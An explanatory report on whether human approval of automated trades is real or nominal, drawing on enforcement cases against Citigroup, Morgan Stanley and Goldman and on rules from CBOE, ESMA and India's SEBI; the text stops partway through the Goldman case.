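# Human Sign-Off in Automated Trading: Cases Where Approval Became a Formality

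## What does it mean for a person to approve an automated trade?

Human sign-off in automated trading is any act (a keystroke, click, confirmation or signature) that a person must perform before an order, a change of limit or a report can go through. Professional trading without algorithms is now the exception, according to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a guidance paper from the European Union's securities regulator. Programs choose prices, split large orders into small ones and time their release. Firms, exchanges and regulators have still kept people at certain points in the process, hoping that a person will notice what a program would miss. Sometimes the review is nominal, meaning that a person performs the sign-off and the system records it, but nobody has examined the decision behind it.

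The usual phrase for such arrangements, "human in the loop", does little to distinguish them. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), a law review article, introduces a definition and then argues that it is misleading. In trading, what approval means depends largely on which click is meant, and the easiest way to identify the clicks is to follow an order through the system.

### One order, from screen to exchange

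In November 2020, a client sold a basket of shares worth US$12.5 million to Citigroup's London-based trading subsidiary. The episode appears in the *Final Notice* (2024) with which the Prudential Regulation Authority, Britain's bank supervisor, fined the subsidiary £33.88 million for weak trading controls. To offset the risk, a trader built a hedging basket in PTE, the desk's order management system, where traders build orders and send them for execution. The trader fixed a price for the basket and routed it to another program, CitiSmart.

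CitiSmart held the firm's execution algorithms, which carry out trading decisions that somebody has already made, such as a decision to sell certain shares. An execution algorithm splits the large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders, often using volume-weighted average price (VWAP), which sizes each child order by how heavily the share has usually traded at that time of day. If a tenth of a share's normal volume trades between 10:00 and 10:30, the algorithm releases roughly a tenth of the order in that half hour. A router then sends the child orders to the exchanges.

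So a person had decided what to trade and software determined most of the rest, which is a common division. The New York Fed's *Algorithmic trading* (2015) described how traders can make an algorithm more or less aggressive, but the algorithm generates the actual orders. Other programs, which European rules call investment decision algorithms, also choose the security.

Before the basket left PTE, a window appeared on the trader's screen with a message that some of the orders carried a client's limit price and would go out as limit orders, which cannot trade at a price worse than the one stated. The trader confirmed the instruction by closing the window. The trader explained that this window appeared often because of problems with market data and limit prices. This time it appeared because of a real fault. A software release meant only for clients' orders had also put price limits on baskets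 that the firm traded for itself, and nobody had told the desk. When the orders filled unusually slowly, the trader went over them with a colleague, and they found the limit and removed it. The firm took a minor loss.

### Where a person has to act

The trader in that episode signed off twice, by sending the order and by closing the window. A firm or a rule may require this kind of sign-off at four points.

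First, a person enters or confirms the order, typing it or loading it from a file and then pressing a key to send it. This step happens whether or not an algorithm was involved in the order, and it is an approval of a machine's work only where software has filled in the fields.

A person can also approve a trade by overriding a soft block, which is an automatic warning or hold that the user can override or release. At Citigroup, the trader who had built the order also dealt with the warnings about it. *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley & Co. LLC* (2014), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes a different arrangement at Morgan Stanley's electronic trading desk, which gave outside customers access to the market. There, a soft block held the customer's order and alerted an account representative, who could release it to the market or reject it. The Citigroup trader was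 checking their own work while the Morgan Stanley representative was checking a stranger's, so they probably failed in different ways.

A hard block is an automatic stop that the individual user cannot override, so getting past one takes more people. Morgan Stanley always used hard blocks for its credit thresholds, which cap how much a customer may trade in a day. To get a larger order through, somebody had to change the threshold. The account representative asked a desk supervisor sitting nearby, who entered the new figure and picked a reason from a drop-down menu, and another supervisor confirmed the change in the system. Because two supervisors must act, this is a stronger control than a soft block on paper, but whether it is stronger in practice depends on what they check before approving the change.

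The last point at which a person signs off is review or certification after the trades are done, when somebody signs a report, an exception list or an annual certificate. No order waits for that signature, and the review is meant to catch a control that has stopped working.

A sign-off can also be missing, which is a different failure. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to a cap on notional value (the total market value of the securities in an order) in their quoting system. A committee should have approved the changes but never saw them, and the Prudential Regulation Authority says the traders did not know they needed approval. Telling them would have partly fixed this problem, but it would not help when a committee approves everything it receives.

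### Approving is not overriding

To "approve" an automated trade can mean consenting to a trade that a machine has proposed and held for approval, or overriding the machine to send a trade it has stopped.

Akin Gump's *Managing the Machine*, a law firm's guide for hedge fund managers, separates systems that propose trades for a human to review and submit from systems that submit orders themselves. It rates the second kind as more dangerous to the market if something glitches. That ranking assumes the human would catch the glitch. Large funds use proposal systems. At the hedge fund Bridgewater, for example, dashboards force a portfolio manager to sign off on any suggested trade, according to the McCombs School of Business' *Keeping Humans in the Loop*.

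When a system proposes a trade and a person approves it without looking, the usual concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. Automation bias doesn't explain why someone would release a blocked order without reading the warning, since a person who trusted the machine too much would leave the order blocked. Perhaps the person releasing it has seen the same warning fifty times that month, or trusts the order more than the filter. The log may record both acts identically, as a user name and a time.

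Some cases are mixed. CitiSmart could suspend an order if the share's price had moved too far since the order arrived, and the order stayed suspended until Citigroup's execution desk resumed it. By resuming the order, the desk overrides the program that stopped it but also lets another program continue as planned.

The distinction matters because two of the best-documented cases are overrides, though people often cite trading as a field where staff approved whatever the algorithm proposed. Morgan Stanley's staff released orders that software had held, and in 2022 a Citigroup trader clicked past 711 warnings about an order the trader had entered by hand. Both cases are good evidence about inattentive sign-off but only indirect evidence about people approving a machine's proposals.

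Firms also have a legal reason to care which act their staff perform. ESMA treats trading as algorithmic if an algorithm set the price, quantity, timing or any other individual parameter of an order, for purposes beyond routing, even if a trader must authorise the order before it leaves. It notes that some may argue that this authorisation means they do not engage in algorithmic trading, and it rejects the argument. The EU's technical standard on algorithmic trading, RTS 6 (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, 2017), does contain a smaller exemption. An investment decision algorithm need not be tested if people carry out its orders by non-automated means. A person in the chain can therefore be useful to a firm whether or not that person reads anything. *Humans in the Loop* lists this sort of regulatory arbitrage among the ways law encourages firms to include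 a human.

### What the rules demand

In the United States, the main rule is the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, adopted in 2010 for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers use their access. A broker's controls must be "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would take a customer past a pre-set credit threshold, have an implausible price or size, or look like duplicates. The broker must keep its financial controls under its direct and exclusive control and review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify the result.

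These duties mostly concern machines. When the SEC adopted the rule, it explained that the financial controls had to be automated and had to act before the trade, because exposure can build up very quickly in electronic markets. It expected brokers to base each credit threshold on research into the customer's business, finances and trading patterns, to document the decision, and to adjust the threshold "as warranted". But the rule sets no procedure for raising a threshold that an order has already hit, and it does not specify who may raise it or what they must check.

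FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, has published advice on some of this. Its *Market Access Rule* lists effective practices that include written steps for handling an order that has triggered a soft block, a recorded rationale for each release, and a separate supervisory review of those rationales. FINRA's examiners still find firms that change credit thresholds during the day without approval or a documented justification, or that have no way to ensure a temporary increase is reversed.

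RTS 6, a copy of which remains in British law, is more explicit about the role of people. Its chapter on the *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires price collars, maximum order values and volumes, and caps on the number of messages a firm sends to an exchange. It also requires a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions and keeps it off until a designated staff member turns it back on. A firm may override its own controls to submit a blocked order only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the override, and a designated individual must authorise it.

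ESMA interprets this strictly, though its briefing is not binding. A stop that the trader or the trading desk can override does not count as a hard block, whatever the firm calls it. Traders should not get around a hard block by splitting the order into pieces that fit under the limit, and a third party's consent is not enough without a thorough review of the limit. For soft blocks, ESMA recommends that the trader have to take an active step to proceed, such as retyping the order's details. This is sensible because retyping a quantity makes the trader at least glance at it.

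RTS 6 also requires that risk and compliance staff have the skills to follow up automatic alerts and enough authority to challenge the traders. It does not specify what "verification" consists of. A risk officer who clicks "verified" without studying the order produces the same entry as one who studies it, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

### Signs that nobody looked

The easiest thing to measure about an approval is how long it took. Morgan Stanley's staff released 20 held orders in one day, each within seconds of the alert. But approval times mean little unless they are compared with how much there was to read. An account representative who has been messaging the customer all morning may know the answer before the alert arrives. A slow approval doesn't prove care either, since an alert can sit unread for most of that time.

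The refusal rate, the share of requests for approval that the reviewer turns down, is a better sign when it stays near zero for a long time. Morgan Stanley produced no documentation of its desk ever refusing to raise the threshold of the customer concerned when an order exceeded it. Here too there is an innocent explanation, which is that the requests were good. Write *p* for the share of requests that deserve refusal, *c* for the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *f* for the share of sound requests refused by mistake. The refusal rate is then

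*r* = *pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*

and an outsider sees only *r*. Suppose one request in a thousand is bad. Over 500 requests even a perfect reviewer has about a 61% chance of meeting nothing to refuse, and leaves the same log as a colleague who never reads. Where bad requests are rare, a refusal rate of zero over a few months is weak evidence. Over tens of thousands of requests it becomes hard to explain away.

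Stock reasons in the record are another sign that approval had become a formality. Morgan Stanley's supervisors most often justified raising a credit threshold by choosing "trading style" from a drop-down menu. Staff told the SEC that this covered how a customer was trading on a particular day, which would fit any order. The form was partly to blame. The menu left no room for further explanation, so a supervisor who had thought hard about the request would have recorded the same two words.

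The remaining sign, a reviewer's failure to catch planted errors, is the most telling and the least used. A firm adds orders or requests it knows to be bad to the queue, with a later safeguard to keep them from reaching the market, and counts how many the reviewer stops. Unlike with the refusal rate, the firm knows how many bad requests there were. A reviewer who catches half of all errors would miss twenty planted ones in a row about once in a million times. However, a reviewer who knows about the test may learn to spot only the planted errors. The Morgan Stanley order documents the other three signs but contains nothing on this one. FINRA recommends testing whether hard blocks trigger when they should, but that tests software, and its list includes no similar test for the people who release soft blocks.

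### What the documents leave out

Most of what is publicly known about sign-off inside trading firms comes from regulators' enforcement papers, which need to be read with some care. Morgan Stanley consented to the SEC's order "without admitting or denying the findings", and the findings bind nobody else. Citigroup's subsidiary paid 30% less than the £48.4 million it would otherwise have owed because it settled early. A firm that settles has good reasons to accept an account of events that it might have disputed in a hearing. The people who signed off usually appear as "the trader" or "a supervisor", and the papers give at most a sentence to their own account of what they were thinking.

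Regulators in such cases also rarely charge anyone with inattention. The SEC faulted Morgan Stanley because its written procedures gave staff no criteria for raising a threshold, and how quickly staff released the held orders is a supporting detail. That detail is probably reliable because it rests on timestamps, but nobody set out to establish whether the staff had looked at the orders.

A bigger distortion is that successful checks rarely leave documents. When a trader reads a warning, sees an extra zero and retypes the order, there is no loss, no investigation and no published notice. Often the firm itself could not count such cases. Citigroup's internal auditors reported in August 2020 that management did not monitor traders' overrides of soft blocks in its cash equities business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. ESMA now expects firms to record at least how many times each control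 triggers, which would help, but calculating a refusal rate also requires a record of what happened after each trigger. The published cases can therefore show how a sign-off fails but not how often, because they leave out the sign-offs that worked.

No first-hand account has turned up from anyone employed only to press "approve" on an algorithm's trades. Such a job is plausible, since ESMA mentions traders who must authorise "single or multiple orders" before submission, but ESMA doesn't describe their daily work. *Blended Automation* (Beunza and Millo, 2015), an ethnography of the New York Stock Exchange as it automated, draws on 29 visits between 2008 and 2010, but the floor traders it describes had a different job. They ran auctions by hand at the open, at the close and in crises, and traded through their own algorithms for the rest of the day. In 2009, one of them was using six screens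 to run a program that bought whenever a share strayed more than three dollars from its average price. He had based the rule on his old gut feeling and was watching to see how it performed.

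## What happened when rules required a human hand on every order?

Some exchanges and regulators have tried to keep a person involved in every order. The best-known story about such a rule comes from Thomas Peterffy, one of the first traders to use computers.

In 1987 Nasdaq had no trading floor, and traders bought and sold by typing orders into a Nasdaq terminal. Peterffy did not want to type, so he and his engineers cut into the terminal's wiring and connected it to their own computer. The computer traded so much that a senior Nasdaq official came to see what was going on and found one terminal attached to a computer. In Kestenbaum's radio profile *'We Built A Robot That Types'*, Peterffy recalls that the official looked at it for a long time, asked how it worked, doubted that it was allowed and left to check. The official then called back to say that the rulebook forbade cutting wires,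 that all orders had to come through the keyboard, and that Peterffy had one week to fix it.

The engineers built a machine with rubber fingers that typed the computer's orders on the keyboard. According to NHPR's *A Father Of High-Speed Trading Thinks We Should Slow Down*, this satisfied Nasdaq's rules, and on busy days the machine typed so fast that it sounded like a machine gun. Exchanges began letting traders connect their computers directly in the 1990s.

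This account comes from Peterffy himself, decades later. Neither version quotes the rule or names the official, so the rule's purpose is hard to know. The typing machine would have complied with a rule meant to protect Nasdaq's terminals from tampering, but it would have defeated the purpose of a rule meant to make a person consider each order. In Peterffy's telling, the official asked for a keyboard and never mentioned a person, so the story is weaker evidence about human oversight than it first appears.

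### A keystroke as a handicap

Thirteen years later, American options exchanges wrote rules that did require human involvement in every order. The Chicago Board Options Exchange (CBOE) ran a system called RAES that automatically filled small customer orders at the quoted price. A market maker, a professional who continuously quotes prices for buying and selling, took the other side of each trade. A customer using a computer to monitor the underlying stock could spot an outdated quote and trade against it before the market maker could change it.

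CBOE responded with Rule 6.8A, which the SEC approved in September 2000. The rule barred orders "created and communicated electronically without manual input" from the exchange's order routing system if RAES could fill them. Computer-generated orders could still reach the exchange by telephone or through a member firm's own network, and floor brokers would then fill them by open outcry. The SEC explained in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2000) that the rule was meant to keep customers with automated order entry from gaining a significant advantage over the market makers on whom CBOE's business model depended. Manual entry was required to slow orders down, and nobody expected the person typing them to judge whether the trades were wise.

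Typing an order's terms into a screen counted as manual input, and so did choosing one displayed order from a list to trade against. Susquehanna Investment Group, a trading firm that supported the rule and was the only one to comment on it, warned that professional traders might have somebody press a key to send a computer-generated order and then call the order manual. Susquehanna asked the SEC to clarify that the ban covered single-keystroke orders. CBOE replied that it could add an interpretation later if this became a problem.

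CBOE told the SEC that professional traders had already had people enter a keystroke to get around similar bans on electronic orders at other exchanges. It named neither the firms nor the people, but this is probably the closest recorded example of a job that consisted of pressing a key for a computer. CBOE proposed to treat an order as electronic even if a person took part, as long as that part was "minimal".

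One of the objections came from Peterffy's own company, Interactive Brokers. In *Proposed Rule Change by the Chicago Board Options Exchange*, its general counsel, Battan (2001), argued that brokers could not enforce such a rule because they see only a stream of data, and a customer's program can imitate a typist, down to random delays of a fraction of a second between keystrokes. He also argued that there was no sensible place to draw the line. An operator who unthinkingly presses a key to release a valuation program's orders would presumably break the rule. Battan asked whether the same would apply to a trader who looks at each order the program suggests and sends or deletes it with a single key, or to one who reads the computer's orders aloud to a voice recognition system. He asked how much human intervention would make an order "slow enough and dumb enough" for market makers to honour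 their quotes.

Interactive Brokers had a stake in this because it served the kind of customer the rule shut out, but his examples show that counting keystrokes cannot distinguish real review from nominal review. The International Securities Exchange (ISE), the first fully automated American options exchange, had a similar rule from its opening in 2000. It dropped the rule in 2005 and told members in *Elimination of Rule 717(f) (Electronic Orders)* (2005) that no restrictions on electronically generated orders remained.

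### India's required click

In India, the requirement affected ordinary investors. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, had defined algorithmic trading in 2012 as any order "generated using automated execution logic", and a broker needed the exchange's permission to offer it. The National Stock Exchange (NSE) describes automated trading on its website as software that generates orders and sends them to the exchange "without the necessity of manual entry". An investor's software could therefore watch prices, apply a strategy and alert the investor to buy. If the investor then clicked to place the order, brokers treated it as manual.

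It is less clear that the law prohibited anything more automatic. Zerodha, a large online broker, told customers in an older version of its help page *What is algo trading?* that full automation "is not permitted for retail traders". The columnist Basu likewise wrote in *Sebi paper skirts illegality of retail algos* (2021) that India had allowed algorithmic trading only for institutional investors. But NSE's *Consolidated Circular for trading through Decision Support Tools/Algorithms* (2012) covered orders that automated logic generates "through the trading member front end", meaning the broker's system. Zerodha's founder, Nithin Kamath, believed the rules did not recognise algorithms running on customers' own computers. Brokers seem to have required the click partly because the law did and partly to avoid other legal requirements.

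These clicks were approvals rather than overrides, so they fit the popular picture of automated trading better than most cases do. They differ from that picture in that the people clicking were private investors using programs they had written or chosen themselves.

Zerodha's Pi bridge connected a customer's program, such as a Python script or a strategy in the charting package AmiBroker, to Pi, the broker's trading terminal. When the program generated an order, the order appeared in a window of "generated alerts" and waited until the customer clicked on it. In its *Pi bridge* announcement, Zerodha called this "semi-automated" and warned that placing an order would need human intervention.

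Many customers wanted their programs to run without them. In a forum thread called *Manually clicking buy/sell in 2 way Semi Auto mode of Pi Bridge*, one customer had written a script to trade at home during office hours and asked whether the waiting alerts were a mistake in the code. After learning that every order needed a click, the customer decided the work had been wasted. Under Zerodha's announcement, another customer asked for a setting that would convert alerts into orders automatically. A third customer was evidently using the click to choose among signals, but had trouble keeping track of them. If the program sent ten and the customer approved four, the other six stayed in the window and were easy to confuse with the next hour's signals.

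*Can I do 1000 plus trades semi automatically daily* describes a plan in which an algorithm would set the size of each order and the writer would "just" click an OK button. India's stock market is open for six and a quarter hours, so a thousand trades would mean a click about every 22 seconds without a break. That might be enough time to read the name of the share and the quantity, but hardly enough to check them against anything. The writer imagined going up to tens of thousands of trades and admitted that nobody could click that often. The writer also worried that SEBI would mistake the clicking for automation, and asked whether one order every five to ten seconds would be slow enough to avoid this. The plan may never have been carried out.

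Streak, a company in Zerodha's investment portfolio, offered something similar to people who could not program. Users built a strategy on its website, and Streak notified them whenever the market met the conditions. With imaginary money, Streak entered the trades automatically. In *Is automatic trading Possible with zerodha streak?*, a user said it had made two such trades during their working day, called this "a great relief" and asked whether it would do the same with real money. The answer was no, because a real trade needed the user's acknowledgment.

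People with jobs complained that they could not watch a screen all day. Streak replied in *Why does the deployed algo in Streak doesn't execute the order automatically?* that it could add automatic orders within a day if SEBI allowed them. A forum member had already written a browser plugin, TradeRocket, that did the clicking. Users logged into Streak and Kite, Zerodha's trading website, started a strategy and could then "sit back and watch". The plugin stopped working when the computer went to sleep, so its author advised people to change their power settings.

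Zerodha did not recommend the plugin, and when it was running, nobody decided whether to place each order. In *Is it mandatory to use trade rocket*, a reply reassured a customer that Streak was permissible without the plugin because "the end decision to place an order is yours to make".

In practice, the click mostly constrained customers who could not program. Those who could had an easier way around it, because Zerodha and other brokers offered an API, an interface that lets a customer's own software send them orders. One user in the Streak discussion asked why the API could trade all day after a single login when Streak could not. Another suggested that a company could not trigger orders for many customers from its own servers, whereas individuals could run what they liked at home at their own risk.

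In October 2021, Kamath explained why a broker could not police any of this. Customers had been using macros, programs that move the mouse and press on-screen buttons, since internet trading began. Zerodha's *The rise of Algo trading platforms & everything you need to know* (2021) concludes that a broker can notice unusual patterns and rates of orders but cannot find out whether a person or a macro clicked the buy button. Kamath had a commercial interest in saying so because Zerodha charged for its API, although he put the API's users at less than 0.05% of customers. Battan had made the same technical argument to the SEC twenty years earlier, and TradeRocket was a working example of it.

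### From the click to the order rate

SEBI ran into the same difficulty two months later. Its consultation paper *Algorithmic Trading by Retail Investors* (2021) acknowledged that brokers could tell which orders came through an API but not whether an algorithm had generated them. SEBI was mainly worried about websites selling ready-made strategies, because these sites could lure investors with guaranteed returns and offered no way to resolve complaints. It proposed treating every order that came through an API as algorithmic. Each strategy would need approval from the exchange and certification from an information systems auditor, and would have to run on the broker's servers.

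Zerodha responded the same day with a note at the top of Kamath's article. The company said SEBI was right to be concerned about the websites, but predicted that brokers would have to withdraw their APIs and that the websites would switch to automation tools outside the brokers' control, which would mean going back to macros. Nobody can check the prediction, because SEBI did not adopt the proposal in that form.

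SEBI set the final rules in its February 2025 circular, *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*. Investors who write their own algorithms must register them with the exchange only if they send orders faster than a set rate, and may share a registered algorithm with their spouse, dependent children and dependent parents. The circular left the rate to an industry body working with the exchanges and SEBI. NSE's May 2025 standards set it at 10 orders per second (Tiwari, 2025, *NSE issues compliance standards to regulate algo trading from August*). The threshold applies separately on each exchange, according to the law firm Finsec Law.

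Below that rate, investors can automate their trading without registration. They must connect from a fixed internet address (a static IP address) that the broker has approved in advance, so that the broker can trace the orders to them. The exchange must register every algorithm from a commercial provider, whatever its order rate, and the broker is responsible for these providers as its agents. If customers cannot see an algorithm's logic, the provider must also register as a research analyst and keep a detailed research report on the algorithm. Exchanges must be able to shut off any single algorithm by its identifier.

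SEBI set the framework to start in August 2025, then moved the start to October. On September 30, SEBI (2025) set milestones for brokers who were still not ready. Those who missed them would be barred from taking on new retail customers for API trading from January 5, 2026. The framework has applied to all brokers since April 1, 2026. The newer version of Zerodha's *What is algo trading?* says customers can automate their trades through the API within the limit of 10 orders per second, and no longer mentions manual intervention.

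### Manual or algorithmic?

A human click on an order matters legally because many duties apply only to algorithmic trading. The EU's main securities directive, MiFID II, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm determines parameters of an order "with limited or no human intervention". A supplementary EU regulation, 2017/565, treats human intervention as limited whenever an automated system follows preset parameters to make decisions at stages such as initiating or generating an order. The classification depends on how much the software decides, which is consistent with ESMA's refusal to treat a trader's authorisation as an exemption.

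The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed a similar test in 2015. Its Regulation AT would have required risk controls and testing for algorithmic trading, and it excluded an order only if a person had manually entered every parameter and left no further discretion to a computer. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 after years of objections, many of them about access to traders' source code. The principles it adopted instead cover all electronic trading, so exchanges can apply them without determining whether a person or a computer composed an order.

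India now classifies an order as algorithmic or non-algorithmic largely by the route it takes. Each order to NSE carries a code whose thirteenth digit indicates, among other things, whether it is algorithmic. NSE's *Corrigendum to "Safer participation of Retail investors in Algorithmic trading"* (2025) requires an algorithmic digit on every order sent through a client's API. Orders from a broker's website or mobile app always have a non-algorithmic digit, but the website or app must capture "only manual order entry of all order attributes", such as the quantity and the limit price.

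The regimes therefore give different answers for an order that software composes and a person merely confirms:

| Rule | What decides the class | An order composed by software and confirmed with one click |
|---|---|---|
| CBOE Rule 6.8A (2000) | Whether there was manual input | Arguably manual, until CBOE moved to exclude "minimal" intervention |
| India before the 2025 framework | Whether a person entered the order | Manual, as brokers understood it |
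| India now, through an API | The route | Algorithmic |
| India now, on a broker's own screen | The route, with manual entry of every attribute | Unclear if software filled in the fields |
| EU | Whether an algorithm set any parameter, beyond routing | Algorithmic |
| CFTC's Regulation AT (never in force) | Whether a person entered every parameter | Algorithmic |

A developer whose users confirm every trade by hand asked on Zerodha's developer forum whether this counts as algorithmic trading (ukriz13, *Clarification on Kite API Offsite Order Execution Post SEBI Algo Circular*). The developer was told that it does not if the orders go through Kite Publisher, a tool with which the customer confirms the order on Kite's own screen. But a forum reply does not bind NSE, and an order that another program has filled in is hard to describe as manual entry of all its attributes. NSE's *Frequently Asked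 Questions (FAQs)* (2025) classifies all orders that clients send through the API as algorithmic, including those within the 10-per-second limit, so even an order that a person composed field by field counts if it is sent that way.

Classifying orders by the route they take is crude but hard to game. Under India's old arrangement, a click kept an order out of the algorithmic class, so investors had a reason to add one but no reason to read anything first. Orders sent through an API are now classified the same way with or without a click.

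### What the click was good for

Requiring a click slows trading down, which was all CBOE wanted. It also limits the number of orders, and this may have been its most useful effect in India. If a faulty program had sent the same order over and over through Pi bridge, the orders would have piled up in the alerts window, and none would have reached the market until the customer clicked. Even a customer who never read the alerts would probably have noticed several hundred of them. The protection disappears once a macro does the clicking, and the people most likely to install one are those whose programs trade most often.

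India's new limit of ten orders a second allows 225,000 orders over a full trading day, far more than the thousand or so that one person hoped to click through by hand. The limit keeps unregistered investors out of high-frequency trading, but a faulty program could still lose its owner a great deal of money while staying well within it. Other controls reduce some of this risk. NSE does not accept algorithmic market orders, which trade at whatever price is available, so each algorithmic order must specify the worst acceptable price.

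The click also attached a responsible person to each order, as the forum reply about the "end decision" showed, but the login already identified the customer. When a macro pressed the button, the order looked manual, and neither the broker nor the exchange could see that a program had placed it. A static IP address and an algorithmic tag identify the customer without hiding the automation.

CBOE's rule and the Indian definitions depended only on whether a person had acted, so people could approve orders without examining them. Some did examine them, like the customer who might approve four signals out of ten. How many others did is unknown, and the forums are a poor guide because customers who were content to read every alert had little reason to post.

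Customers who had written a trading rule and tested it on past prices had some reason not to review every order. They had already examined the decision, and second-guessing individual signals may lead to worse results, since a fixed rule is partly meant to keep fear and greed out of trading. For them, the useful time to review is before the program starts, and again if it begins to behave strangely. This argument does not apply to people who bought a strategy whose logic they could not see. They had not examined the rule, and a notification to buy a certain share at a certain price gave them little to judge it by, however long they looked at it.

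## Did staff who could release held orders or lift blocks examine them?

Brokers and banks employ staff who can release an order that software has held, or lift a block on a whole stream of orders. Unlike the Indian investors who clicked through their own programs' alerts, these staff judge trades that somebody else chose. At Morgan Stanley in 2012, the held orders came from a trader who was committing fraud. At Goldman Sachs in 2013, they came from a misconfigured program. For more than four years, another Goldman team handled more held requests than it could read.

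### Morgan Stanley and the Apple orders

On the morning of October 25, 2012, David Miller, a sales trader at the Connecticut broker Rochdale Securities, received an instant message from a customer that read "b 125 ok (per ½ hr)". Taken literally, this was an order to buy 125 Apple shares every half hour, or 1,625 over the day. Miller bought 125,000 every half hour. He and an accomplice had agreed to word the message so that he could later claim to have misread it, according to *Rochdale Securities Trader Admits To Fraudulent Scheme Involving Nearly $1 Billion Purchase*, an announcement from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Connecticut. Apple was due to report earnings after the market closed. The two planned to share the profit if its price rose, and if it fell, Miller would blame human error and Rochdale would have to absorb the loss.

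He bought 1,625,000 shares for almost $1 billion through several trading platforms. About 860,200 of them, worth roughly $525 million, went through Morgan Stanley's electronic trading desk. There, a single Rochdale order above $10 million triggered a soft block, and net purchases above $200 million in a day triggered a hard one. The $200 million figure was the standard limit for the "starter bucket" in which Morgan Stanley placed Rochdale when it became a customer in 2009. Morgan Stanley had no written guidelines for setting a new customer's limit.

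Staff received 20 soft block alerts from 10:59 a.m. to 3:50 p.m., 19 for orders above $10 million and one for an order with a wrong price. They released every order within seconds. The SEC order gives exact times for one alert, which arrived at 11:22:53 and which staff cleared at 11:23:02. Nine seconds is long enough to read the customer's name, the share and the size. The desk could have taken longer, because Rochdale's alerts came on average once every 15 minutes, although the same staff presumably had other customers to look after.

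Raising the $200 million limit involved more people. The desk raised it to $500 million at about 12:39 p.m. and to $750 million at about 3:23 p.m. Miller had not asked for the increases and did not know that Rochdale was near its limit. The account representative, who was exchanging instant messages with him, noticed that his orders would exceed it. She checked with him that he had not entered them by mistake, then spoke briefly to a supervisor sitting nearby. The supervisor entered the new limit or told a colleague to, with "trading style" as the reason. Another supervisor confirmed the change, and nobody told Rochdale about it.

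The representative did check the size with Miller, which was a sensible way to catch a typing error. But Miller had added the three extra zeros on purpose, and he told her the size was correct. The SEC (2013) complaint against him alleges that he fraudulently confirmed the size of the trades to at least one broker, which then raised Rochdale's limits. The complaint does not name the broker, but the description fits Morgan Stanley.

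### What the limit was for

A credit threshold protects the broker against a customer who cannot pay, so an order can be what the customer intended and still be far too large. By the end of the day, Rochdale had bought $525 million of Apple shares through Morgan Stanley alone, and every 1% fall in the price would cost it about $5.25 million on those shares. Apple closed less than 1% lower the next day. Rochdale lost about $5.3 million on its whole position, which left it with less capital than the law required, and it went out of business.

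One supervisor who confirmed the increases mistakenly believed that the thresholds existed mainly to catch "fat finger" errors, such as an extra zero. If that had been true, the desk's behaviour would have been reasonable, because Miller had told the representative that the orders were not mistakes and there was nothing else to check. The supervisor could not have learned otherwise from Morgan Stanley's written procedures, which contained no criteria.

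The desk also failed to stop a real pricing error. The software had found it, but a person sent the order within seconds, like the other 19. The SEC does not say how wrong the price was or whether it did any harm.

When staff raised the limit a second time, they had more information than at 12:39, because Rochdale had set off numerous alerts and they had already more than doubled its limit once. The SEC found that they considered neither fact. The new limit was also unusual for Rochdale. Its largest earlier increase, on April 2, 2012, had taken the limit to $500 million, and the desk had put it back to $200 million the next day.

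The same history probably helps explain why nobody worried. Morgan Stanley had changed Rochdale's daily limit on five earlier dates and its single-order limit on six, at one point to $50 million. Rochdale also traded for institutions, so it had ordinary reasons to send large orders. Another request to raise its limits may have looked routine to a supervisor who remembered the earlier changes.

A more careful supervisor might still have failed to uncover the fraud. Miller had told his colleagues that the customer was buying back shares it had earlier borrowed and sold, that it had the money, and that it bore the risk. If Morgan Stanley had called Rochdale's management, it might have heard the same story. But a supervisor could have refused the increase without discovering the fraud. It would have been enough to ask how large a loss Rochdale itself could survive, which didn't depend on Miller's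 story about the customer.

Morgan Stanley settled the case for $4 million and has updated its written rules, McCrank reports in *Morgan Stanley Fined $4M Over Rule Lapse*. FINRA now lists training traders on how to request a temporary increase and when to release an order from a soft block as an effective practice. Such training might at least have taught the supervisor what the limit was for.

### What the second supervisor added

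Requiring two supervisors should make a mistake much less likely, but only if the second one actually looks. Suppose the first supervisor misses a bad request with probability *m*, and the second judges a share *s* of requests afresh and otherwise relies on the first. If the second is just as fallible and their mistakes are independent, the probability that a bad request gets past both is

*m*(1 − *s*) + *m*²*s*

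If two supervisors each miss one in five of the bad requests they check, and the second checks every request, 4% of bad requests get through. If the second checks only one in ten, 18.4% get through, hardly better than the 20% with one supervisor.

Morgan Stanley's system showed the second supervisor, who confirmed an increase, only the customer's name, the new figure and a standard reason. A supervisor who wanted to know more had to ask the colleague who had just entered the change. That colleague had heard about it from the representative, so every approval relied on one conversation in which Miller lied to the representative.

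A fresh look also wouldn't have helped much if both supervisors had misunderstood the limit. Two people who check only for typing errors will both approve an order that has none, even if it has other problems. The formula assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently, but colleagues who learned the job at the same desk, without written criteria, are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

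The daily limit would not count as a hard block under ESMA's current guidance for European firms, because the trading desk could raise it after a short conversation.

### Goldman's circuit breakers

Goldman Sachs ran a program that tried to pair customers' orders for options (contracts giving the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price) with trades Goldman itself was willing to make, known as axes. The program was supposed to hold these axes until a suitable customer order arrived. *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, a post on the law blog SEC Actions, explains that only matched pairs would go to an exchange.

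On August 19, 2013, Goldman switched to a new system. The employee who configured it did not "fully understand" how options orders now moved through it, and nobody adequately reviewed his work, according to National Law Review's *Bridging the Week* (2015), which quotes the SEC's order. The next morning, the software turned the waiting axes into live orders priced at $1 each. In less than an hour, before regular trading began, Goldman sent about 16,000 of them to the exchanges.

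Two automatic safeguards might have stopped them. Goldman checked the prices of outgoing orders, but the SEC (2015) found that it allowed an unreasonably wide range before the market opened, and that the bands it used during the day would have caught thousands of the $1 orders. Goldman also had circuit breakers that shut off outgoing options orders when messages were leaving too fast. The circuit breakers worked, but staff in Mission Control, the unit that monitored the bank's trading systems, lifted them by hand repeatedly before the opening and for two minutes after it.

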